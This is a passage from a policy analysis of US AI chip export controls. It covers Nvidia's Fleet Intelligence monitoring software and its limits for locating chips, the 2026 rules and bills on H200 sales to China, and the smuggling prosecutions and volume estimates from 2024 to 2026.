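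Even on the highest estimate, the cost would be small next to the profits of the big chip companies. IAPS expected a software system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It roughly estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 at the start and $2,000 to $6,500 a year afterwards. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives under $1 million for developing the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. It credits IAPS for these numbers, but IAPS's own total is much lower, and the source of the higher figure is unclear.

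In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still listed chip location as an unsolved question. By May 2025, according to AI Frontiers, Nvidia had acknowledged that it could build a system to send limited data, including a chip's location. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told AI Frontiers that the firmware would not be much work for Nvidia. Petrie has worked as a firmware engineer at Intel, but his employer at the institute has an interest in the answer. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has since worked on H100 chips. They rate the method as highly effective and think companies could introduce it within about a year.

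That rating is for a system with properly placed servers and a duty to take part. Nvidia's product had neither when it came out.

### What Nvidia released

Nvidia first offered the software to selected customers in an early-access programme under the name Nvidia GPU Health. It made the software generally available on 11 May 2026, according to *NVIDIA Launches Fleet Intelligence for GPU Monitoring* (Pinkston, 2026). By then Nvidia called it Fleet Intelligence and offered it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs.

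Customers install a small program, called the agent, on each server. It collects readings such as temperature, power use and memory errors and sends them to a service that Nvidia runs. Customers can view their machines on a dashboard, either worldwide or by "compute zone", a group of machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. They can also set alerts and download reports.

Nvidia said at the release that the service also checks each chip's integrity by attestation. The agent collects measurements of the GPU's internal software and settings, which the GPU signs with its own certificate, and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service. The attestation service compares them with reference values that Nvidia creates when it builds the GPU's firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily, and customers can also run it on demand.

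Attestation can show that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but not where the chip is. A genuine Blackwell chip would pass in Shenzhen as well as in Texas. To estimate a chip's location, Nvidia has to measure how long the signed reply takes to reach known places or use other evidence, such as the network address.

It is uncertain whether the public release included Nvidia's timing method. Nvidia did not describe one in its December post or its May announcement. A compute zone seems to be a label that customers attach to their machines when they enrol them, which is useful to an honest operator but is not independent evidence. In their study, published in late summer 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described the timing method as in development and reportedly due first on Blackwell chips.

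Some coverage was less cautious. Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the data "can pinpoint where each GPU is physically operating". Even the method that Nvidia's official described to Reuters would not be that precise.

### What the software cannot show

A chip can respond to timing messages only after someone has installed it, switched it on and connected it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the timing method therefore cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse. This is a serious gap, because a dishonest distributor can send chips to China before anyone has switched them on. Chips in honest data centres may also fail to respond, because firewalls usually block such messages unless operators let them through.

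A chip's failure to report is informative only if officials or the seller expected it to report, and for that they need a list of which chips exist, who owns them and where they should be. IAPS recommended combining timing with a central register of chips, and the Chip Security Act would have allowed Commerce to keep one. Without a register, a chip that has never reported looks the same as one whose owner has no interest in Nvidia's dashboard.

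The signature proves only that whoever answered had the key. Petrie told AI Frontiers that the key sits on the chip itself and is very hard to remove. Tee and Happel (2026) are less confident. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, they note that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing features to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. If a key leaked, another device could use it to answer for a chip that had been moved elsewhere.

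Tee and Happel suggest identifying chips by small manufacturing differences, which slightly change the results of a special calculation. The maker would run the calculation on each chip before selling it and record the results. A server would later have the chip repeat the calculation with a particular starting number and compare the answer with the record. In tests on 24 rented H200 chips, they matched a result to the right chip 98.8% of the time, and every time when they took the better of two runs.

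The difficulty is that each run took about 2.9 seconds, while the distances that matter correspond to a few thousandths of a second. A 1% variation in running time would be 29 ms, equivalent to 2,900 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the running time has to be consistent, and that they still need to test more chips, different temperatures and chips that have been in transport. Alpay and Alpay also propose physical fingerprints. They separated two chips perfectly, but the chips were different models, which made the test easier.

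*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a stronger hardware option, a secure processor beside the AI chip with a tamper-proof enclosure around both. Development might take one to two years, and producing the devices and fitting them to existing chips might take another year. In one version, the chip would destroy itself if someone tried to extract the key. Nvidia's objection to kill switches would apply much more directly to this version than to a timed message, because a faulty enclosure could wreck a working machine.

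Many chips already in use are also too old for the full check. Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper chips but attests only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin, and Nvidia did not list Ampere as supported at all. Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* does show how to attest a system with several H100s, but the operator has to run all of them in a special mode. All four models in the dispute over DeepSeek's stock (A100, H100, H800 and H20) belong to the Ampere or Hopper generations, so the software as released would have done little to settle that dispute even if every operator had used it.

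Nvidia told Reuters that the software also cannot disable a chip, so a chip located in Shenzhen would keep working. Supporters of the Chip Security Act accept this limit. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, wrote in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, although its text only avoids requiring them.

The software's biggest weakness for Congress's purpose was that customers could decline to install it. For this reason, Jacobs concluded that it was unlikely to work as a meaningful control on smuggling. Operators who had moved their chips to China would not install it, and most of those who did would have nothing to hide. Wider use among honest customers would help only if someone then looked for the chips not running it.

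An opt-in tool is still somewhat useful to a buyer who wants to be trusted. IAPS presented location verification as a way for owners to make claims about their chips that others can check, and a data centre in Malaysia might accept that if it meant faster deliveries or fewer inspections. Avellar and Grunewald would use timing as the first check, followed by a video inspection or a visit if something looked wrong. But both ideas depend on a seller or government rewarding or requiring participation, and Nvidia had offered its software only as an option.

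## Winter 2025 to 2026: H200 sales to China and the fight over who approves them

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship H200 chips to "approved customers" in China, with 25% going to the United States, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The H200, another Hopper chip, is far more powerful than the H20. On the same day, federal authorities unsealed the $160 million smuggling case, which involved H100s and H200s, according to the data-centre firm Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*.

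The government was therefore prosecuting people over a chip that the president had just agreed to sell. An administration that wanted to sell H200s still had good reason to pursue smugglers, because they avoided the licences that let the government choose the buyer, limit the quantity and collect its share. But many members of Congress wanted to keep strong chips out of China whoever supplied them. The four Republicans who had introduced the Chip Security Act in the House also sponsored a bill that would let Congress block the licensed sales.

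### The conditions

Commerce put the president's decision into effect on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance combines the number of operations a chip can do per second with the size of the numbers it works on. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits, while Nvidia's top Blackwell chips exceed the processing limit. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

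An applicant has to certify that the exports will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or use factory capacity that American buyers need. For each product, the total processing power it sends to China may not exceed half of what it has delivered to American customers. Under that wording, a chip designed only for China would have a quota of zero because it has no American sales. The buyer cannot be a military user and must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

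An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples from each shipment. This helps explain how the government gets its 25%, because Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and so must enter the United States before going to China. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), Trump imposed a 25% import duty on 14 January on chips with similar but not identical specifications. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the administration chose an import duty. Critics have still questioned its legality, as Khawam notes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026).

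The easier terms cover only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments to China from third countries and for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. A Chinese firm would therefore be more likely to get H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw "significant verification challenges" in the certifications. Buyers could redirect the chips once they were in China, and the most likely buyers had documented ties to the Chinese military. BIS promised to check the certifications routinely, by any method it thought appropriate. But none of the nine items that applicants must certify requires a chip to report its location, although the White House had told agencies to explore location verification six months before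 Commerce wrote the new terms for selling powerful chips to China.

### How many chips were sold

Khawam puts the quota at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. Sales were held up on both sides. In January, Sacks, the White House AI adviser, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By early March, Beijing had given large technology companies conditional approval to buy, reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well, but American licensing terms were delaying shipments.

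Nvidia said on its November 2026 earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200s, the journalist Maggie Eastland reported in December. It earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, and told investors to expect no revenue from China. It is unclear how many H200s had reached China by mid-2026 or by the time sales stopped.

### American buyers first

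While Trump was opening the Chinese market, Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve US customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed the bill. The Senate Banking Committee text applied to data-centre chips and provided for "trusted United States persons", a category that also appeared in later bills.

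In September 2025 Moolenaar offered a stricter amendment in the House. It called on Commerce to deny licences for any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, which would include the H200 (U.S. House, 2025). It would also have required Commerce to hold back weaker chips while American buyers were waiting for them.

The GAIN AI Act had support in both parties and passed the Senate, but Congress left it out of the final NDAA for fiscal 2026. Eastland writes that Nvidia led the lobbying against it, backed by the White House. At a hearing with Huang in December 2026, Banks claimed that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. When Banks reminded Huang that he had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States, Huang said he did not recall this, though he had said it to reporters at the Capitol a year before.

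Commerce's January rule kept part of the idea by requiring applicants to certify that their exports won't delay American orders, but Commerce can change the rule without Congress.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

On the day Trump signed the NDAA, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House, 2025). The bill would have required BIS to notify Congress before licensing any powerful AI chip for China, but would still have let it license even the strongest.

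Mast's substitute, which the committee took up in January, added a class of "restricted" chips that BIS could not license at all. Mast said it was based partly on "technical assistance" from the administration, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

| Chip | Commerce rule, January 2026 | Committee's bill, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H200, MI325X | Case-by-case review | Licence possible after notice to Congress and a wait |
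| Top Blackwell chips (21,000 or more) | Presumption of denial | Denial in every case |
| Chip of 4,800 or more, first marketed after 1 January 2026 | Easier terms only for chips already on sale in the United States | Denial in every case |

The numbers are for total processing performance, and both classes have lower limits for chips that pack more performance into a small area. The bill also covers some slower chips with fast memory, which could include the H20. Oddly, the last row would ban a new chip weaker than the H200 while the H200 could still be licensed. But Nvidia had repeatedly designed chips to fall just under the limits, and the drafters wanted to prevent it from doing so again.

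The bill also made some exports easier. A trusted US company, such as a large cloud provider, would no longer need a licence under the chip rules to install covered chips outside the arms-embargoed countries, provided it kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, it would have to meet security standards, screen its customers, submit to yearly audits or attestations, and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Owners from countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company. These conditions matter for diversion because they keep the chips with a company that American officials can reach, instead of a distributor who may resell them.

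The committee approved the bill on 21 January by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia, both Republicans, voted no and did not explain why at the meeting. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, had introduced a bill in December to ban H200 sales, but he supported Mast's bill because it would keep Blackwells out of China for at least two years. The committee voted along party lines to reject a Democratic amendment declaring that H200 sales to China endangered national security.

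### One application under the bill

Mast filed the bill again in June 2026 as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House, 2026). The text matches Khawam's account of the January version, so it can be used to follow a single case, such as an American company's application to send 10,000 H200s to a cloud provider in Shanghai.

At first, BIS would have to refuse within one business day. The bill would cancel every existing licence for such chips and freeze new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". This document would have to assess, among other things, whether China would slow its own chip production if it could buy American chips.

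Once the freeze ended, the application would still have to meet Commerce's January rule. If American customers had received 400,000 H200s and China 150,000, the quota would be 200,000 and the new order would fit within it.

If BIS and the other agencies that review licences wanted to approve the sale, BIS would send the application and the proposed licence to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. BIS would have to certify that the licence had "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure the buyer did not, and would not, support China's military, intelligence or surveillance services. It would also have to explain how the licence conditions dealt with Chinese laws that oblige companies to help the security services. Other certifications would cover the supply of chips to Americans, the US lead in computing power, and national security.

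No official could honestly sign the certification for some buyers. For example, the Defense Department lists Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, as a "Chinese Military Company". The certification might therefore stop more sales than any vote in Congress would.

The waiting period would then begin. If BIS sent the papers on 1 March, it could issue the licence on 31 March at the earliest. For papers sent between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress takes its summer break, the wait would be 60 days. BIS expected its January rule to add about 100 licence applications a year, so the committees might have received one or two notices a week.

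To stop the sale, Congress would have to enact a joint resolution before the 30 days ran out. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure, so the House and Senate would have less than three weeks to pass the resolution if they wanted time to override a veto. Mast's December bill would have given such resolutions priority in both chambers, but the June text did not. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks and the Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced in April with four colleagues, contained the waiting period but no clause on a resolution.

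If Congress did nothing, BIS could issue the licence when the wait ended. MS NOW wrongly reported that the two committees would have to approve each licence.

### The president's hands and the comparison with arms sales

A few days before the vote, Sacks shared a post on X claiming that the bill would restrict the president's power over chip exports and weaken his position against China, and commented "Correct". Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise Trump to sell H200s, but that he himself advised against it.

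Sacks's objection is strongest against the ban on restricted chips. The bill has no waiver, even for emergencies, so a president could not offer Blackwells to Beijing in a negotiation. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, could think of no plausible emergency that would require sending such chips to China, Russia or Iran. But he argued for replacing the ban with notice and review, because a ban written into law can outlast the reasons for it. The objection is weaker for H200s, since the president could veto a resolution and would usually win.

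Some critics also claimed that the bill intruded on the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the president's authority over exports comes largely from statutes that Congress passed. In 1998, after concerns about technology reaching China, Congress moved commercial satellites under the stricter export rules for weapons.

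Mast defended the bill by comparing it to Congress's review of arms sales. Since 1976 the government has had to tell Congress about major sales before approving them, and he argued that chips with military uses deserve the same treatment. If the chips were only for video games, he said, he would have no business interfering. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish think tank, made the same comparison.

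But the arms-sales record suggests that the formal procedure is weak. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales this way, and none has succeeded. The system works mainly because the State Department informally consults the committees first and generally waits when a senior member objects. The bill does not create such a practice, and the administration might not respect one if it existed. In February 2025 the administration overrode a committee member's hold and proceeded with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. The bill would still let Congress learn who was buying the chips and require officials to defend each sale.

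Darrell Issa, the California Republican who voted present, worried about delay. "Congress is not a good regulator," he told the committee. He suggested holding the review at the start of the application process, which would make it more like the informal consultation on arms sales.

About a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill online within two days, in strikingly similar words, and two of them made the same typing error. The publication Model Republic documented the posts and linked several of the accounts to a public relations firm known for undisclosed paid campaigns, but did not identify who had paid. Mast accused Nvidia, which has not confirmed any connection. The evidence suggests the posts were coordinated but does not show who was behind them.

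### Would a refusal help Huawei?

The administration had reasons besides revenue to allow the sales. Sacks argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips gave Washington leverage and was better than pushing China to build its own. On this view, strict controls had already helped Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, take customers from American firms. Huang has made much the same argument. Some analysts thought Nvidia could earn up to $30 billion a year from the sales.

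The argument depends on Chinese companies buying American chips instead of Chinese ones, and on Beijing letting them. But Beijing told companies not to buy the H20, then to pause orders for the H200, and later tied imports to purchases of domestic chips. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association said in January that the purpose of importing was "to catch up better". If that is the policy, China would use American chips until Huawei could supply enough of its own, and Washington's leverage would shrink as Chinese production grew.

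Opponents of the sales also doubt that Huawei could replace Nvidia soon. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called China's inability to make advanced chips at scale its "central bottleneck" in AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wanted to stop all AI chip exports to China and thought Beijing's reluctance to buy was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, likened the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, though his company competes with the Chinese firms that would get the chips.

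Neither side can be sure how fast Huawei would grow without American competition, which is probably why the drafters asked for an assessment in the strategy. But Sacks's own remark that China was rejecting the H200 shows that permission to sell is not enough to keep Chinese firms dependent on Nvidia.

### Legal sales and smuggling

In principle, legal sales could take business away from smugglers. A company that can buy H200s with a warranty and technical support has less reason to pay a middleman for chips with false papers. But the 25% duty and the conditions make the legal chips less attractive. Buyers linked to the military would fail the checks and still need a smuggler, as would anyone who wanted Blackwells.

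Legal sales also make smuggled chips harder to recognise. Nvidia launched the H200 after the October 2023 rule, so until the licensed sales began, any H200 in a Chinese data centre was strong evidence of a violation. After that, an investigator would have to know which machines BIS had licensed. Likewise, a location-tracking signal from Shanghai would prove little unless officials could match the chip to a list of licensed ones, and the certifications in Commerce's rule include no serial numbers. The legal chips could also pass to an unapproved user within China.

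The best available evidence on whether legal sales reduce smuggling comes from sales of earlier chips. Nvidia lawfully sold the H800 and later the H20 in China, but prosecutors still brought cases over smuggled H100s and H200s. A legal supply of weaker chips evidently did not end demand for stronger ones, although there might have been more smuggling without that supply. The H200 sales provide very little evidence because Beijing obstructed them and Nvidia stopped them within a year. Measuring their effect would require steady legal sales and a reliable count of smuggled chips, and neither existed by late 2026.

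## Smuggling cases and estimates, 2024 to 2026

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips that smugglers have taken to China. American prosecutors have described a few schemes in detail, and researchers have combined those cases with press reports on the black market in China to estimate the total. Their central estimates are in the hundreds of thousands of chips, with very wide ranges. The court cases are firmer evidence, but no jury has yet heard most of the allegations in them.

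### The Florida and Texas cases

On 19 November 2025, federal agents arrested two American citizens and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States, over exports of Nvidia chips to China. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), two of them used Janford Realtor, a Tampa company they owned that never took part in a property deal, as a front. Prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor bought chips, that another defendant supplied some through his electronics company in Alabama, and that the group used false papers to send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

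Prosecutors describe four shipments. Two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Officers stopped the other two, which consisted of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. The four defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China to fund the scheme and never applied for a licence. They had only been charged when the department announced the case.

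The Texas case was larger and further along. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export on 10 October 2025, and the court unsealed the records in December. Prosecutors wrote in the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* that Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu falsified the shipping papers, and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the chips.

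Most of the $160 million worth of chips did not get through, though press reports often treat that figure as the value of those that did. Hsu paid a supplier in North Carolina about $53 million, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China through Singapore and Malaysia, according to the local news site Covering Katy. The US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, valued the shipments that officers prevented at roughly $100 million in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). He also called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI diversion case. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing due on 18 February 2026.

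Prosecutors charged two more men in the same investigation. Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, allegedly obtained chips through buyers who claimed that the customers were in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. Workers at several American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, allegedly found people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics firm, told them not to mention China, and later discussed what story might persuade the authorities to release a detained shipment. Both men were in custody when the department announced the charges, which were then still allegations.

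### The Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

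The alleged route resembles the one servers follow in lawful trade. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had executives at a South-East Asian firm, "Company-1", order servers as if for the firm's own use. According to prosecutors, Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1, and a logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly wrote false records so that Supermicro's compliance staff would approve the orders.

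Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, the figure in most headlines. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth went to China, and that covers only the few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that "most" of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction ended up there, so the total that went to China could be well over $1 billion. In May 2025, the month those shipments allegedly ended, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. Prosecutors did not charge Nvidia, and they allege that the defendants also deceived the compliance staff of the company that built the servers.

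The alleged deception matters for the argument about tracking. Prosecutors say the defendants set out thousands of "dummy" servers, which looked like the real machines but did not work, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. Some allegedly stood in a rented warehouse for a Supermicro audit in August 2025. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker later prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection, and that surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial numbers.

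David Sacks had argued a few months earlier that sending someone to count racks was an easy way to check on exported chips. The defendants allegedly prepared for that kind of check. A dummy server could not have passed a test in which the chip signs a message, because it has no chip and no key. But an inspector who asked to see the servers running would presumably have noticed that the dummies did not work. An electronic check would only have shown that the real machines were missing, unless someone in China had connected them and allowed them to respond.

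Sun changed his plea to guilty in October 2026. He admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that he will be sentenced on 8 September 2027 and that the details of his agreement with prosecutors are not public. His plea makes it hard to argue that there was no scheme, but it does not prove what Liaw knew or did.

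Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang remains a fugitive. Tom's Hardware also reported that Company-1 was Thai and that the servers went to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, which denies receiving them. The Department of Justice named neither company in its announcement.

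In later cases reported by Tom's Hardware, Taiwan indicted nine people over smuggled B300s, which are among Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and American authorities arrested the head of a technology company in California over $300 million worth of servers.

### Estimating the total

To add up different chip models, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing capacity. The 400 A100s in the Florida case count as 126 H100-equivalents. An estimate that uses the full $2.5 billion puts about 80,000 chips in the servers in the Supermicro case. These count as 141,000 H100-equivalents because about half were probably B200s.

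The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published the first detailed estimate of smuggling, for 2024, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its researchers multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the number of chips each sold in a year. The evidence came largely from journalists who had talked to the sellers. CNAS noted that one smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, and that sellers described relabelling shipments as tea or toys. Selling the chips is not illegal in China, so sellers advertise, which is how reporters could find them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips.

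The estimate's weak point is the volume per seller, which CNAS put at 204 to 12,000 chips a year, an almost sixtyfold range. Sellers also have reasons to exaggerate to possible customers, and the reporters spoke to only some of the shops they found.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the fullest estimate so far. It puts the number of H100-equivalents that had reached China by the end of 2025 at 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of the AI computing power in China and roughly 3% of the world's.

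Epoch AI reached its figure by two methods. One started with alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, which added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Its central assumption was that investigators and reporters had found about a quarter of the traffic. This method gave a central figure of 530,000.

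Epoch AI's other method counts sellers and their sales, as CNAS did, but sets a higher limit for the months in 2025 when Washington had also restricted the H20 and demand for smuggled chips rose. After allowing for buyers who arrange their own imports, Epoch AI got 700,000. The two results are encouragingly close, but they aren't independent, because some of the same chips may appear in both and much of the evidence for each comes from press investigations.

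| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, projected CNAS's 2024 figure forward. Since Epoch AI also borrowed CNAS's method and some of its numbers, the agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, all three are wrong in the same direction. The estimates differ more on computing power than on the number of chips, mainly because Epoch AI assumed that around half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s.

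Most of the uncertainty about the diversion list comes from two items, which together make up about nine-tenths of it. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose inventory did not match its imports, accounts for another 111,000. Epoch AI assumed in its model that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case had reached China, and it allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips had.

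The assumption about undiscovered smuggling is even weaker. Epoch AI drew partly on studies of tax evasion, where the authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. Chip smuggling may be easier to discover, since catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments, or harder, since the goods end up in a country that does not help American investigators. Epoch AI put the upper limit for detection at 80% in its main text but at 60% in a footnote. It says the evidence does not show whether the detection rate is very low or very high.

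PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* describes a narrower figure from the Financial Times, which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had gone to China in three months of 2025, with "no evidence" that Nvidia was involved or knew. That period includes the weeks of the alleged $510 million in Supermicro shipments, and Supermicro servers were popular with the sellers in the newspaper's investigation. Epoch AI could not tell how many machines were in both figures, so adding them would probably count some twice.

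### Why one study traced only $13.4 million

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips in trade data. They passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025 and were worth about $13.4 million in total. That is about a fortieth of the value that prosecutors allege went to China in a few weeks in the Supermicro case.

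These figures are compatible because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. Its search would miss the H100s that Hsu described as adapter modules, Gong's relabelled goods, and servers in unmarked boxes. The search was also limited to shipments through three countries, while the alleged Supermicro route ran through Taiwan and, reportedly, Thailand.

The shipments that C4ADS traced averaged about $268,000 each. Supermicro's servers cost around $31,000 per chip according to Epoch AI's figures, so at that price a typical shipment would have been a single server with eight GPUs. The search therefore seems to have found traders who moved a few machines at a time without hiding what the machines were.

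Prosecutors could use the defendants' encrypted messages, the false records sent to Supermicro and surveillance footage from a warehouse, while C4ADS had only public and commercial records and no power to demand others. It wrote that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume", and $13.4 million is best read as a minimum for the most careless part of the trade. No court has tested whether each of the 50 shipments broke the law.

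In a July fact sheet, C4ADS (2026) also examined Chinese government procurement records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, under contracts dated between July 2025 and January 2026. The number is again tiny, but the records show where the chips ended up, which American indictments rarely do. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, although C4ADS did not show what they used the chips for.

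### What prosecutions can show about volume

A conviction or guilty plea can establish a minimum for the amount smuggled. Hsu's case provides evidence that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, which Epoch AI counts as 1,776 H100s. An indictment can provide only a provisional minimum, and its headline figure may include purchases, attempted exports and seized goods.

Prosecutions reveal very little about smuggling that has not been prosecuted. The Florida and Texas cases together account for about 1,900 H100-equivalents that reached China. A single indictment in March 2026 raised the alleged total about seventyfold, though the servers had left months or years before. The cases public at the end of 2025 therefore suggested far less smuggling than prosecutors now allege.

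For the same reason, a rising number of cases does not show that smuggling is rising, since prosecutors may be looking harder. Fortune (2026) reported that BIS had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the previous 12 months, but this amount covers semiconductor technology in general and partly reflects how large a penalty the law allows. Researchers at CSIS expect evasion to be more common than people suspect. Their *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* identifies 11 possible tactics, from the first purchase to the final transshipment, and argues that combining them increases the risk.

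Epoch AI thinks smuggling increased from 2024 to 2025, partly because Washington restricted more chips, and may since have fallen because several large operations were broken up. It could not measure any reduction. Its estimates leave out chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

### The senators' letter

Four days after prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro charges, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. They asked him to pause and review all active export licences for advanced Nvidia chips and servers bound for China and for intermediaries in South-East Asia, including Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore. According to the text published by the Senate Banking Committee, they also said that BIS should not reauthorise any licence before making independent checks.

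The senators argued that BIS, when deciding on licences, should stop relying on the word of executives who stand to profit from a sale, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026). They also cited the broad definition of knowledge in the export rules. In announcing the letter, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) used the $510 million figure rather than the larger $2.5 billion.

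Suspending export licences would not have stopped the alleged scheme, because neither the defendants nor Supermicro had a licence. The servers went first to a South-East Asian buyer that claimed to be the final user, and sales of that kind often needed no licence. A suspension would have affected exporters that had applied for permission and told BIS where their chips were going, including Nvidia with its licensed H200 sales to China.

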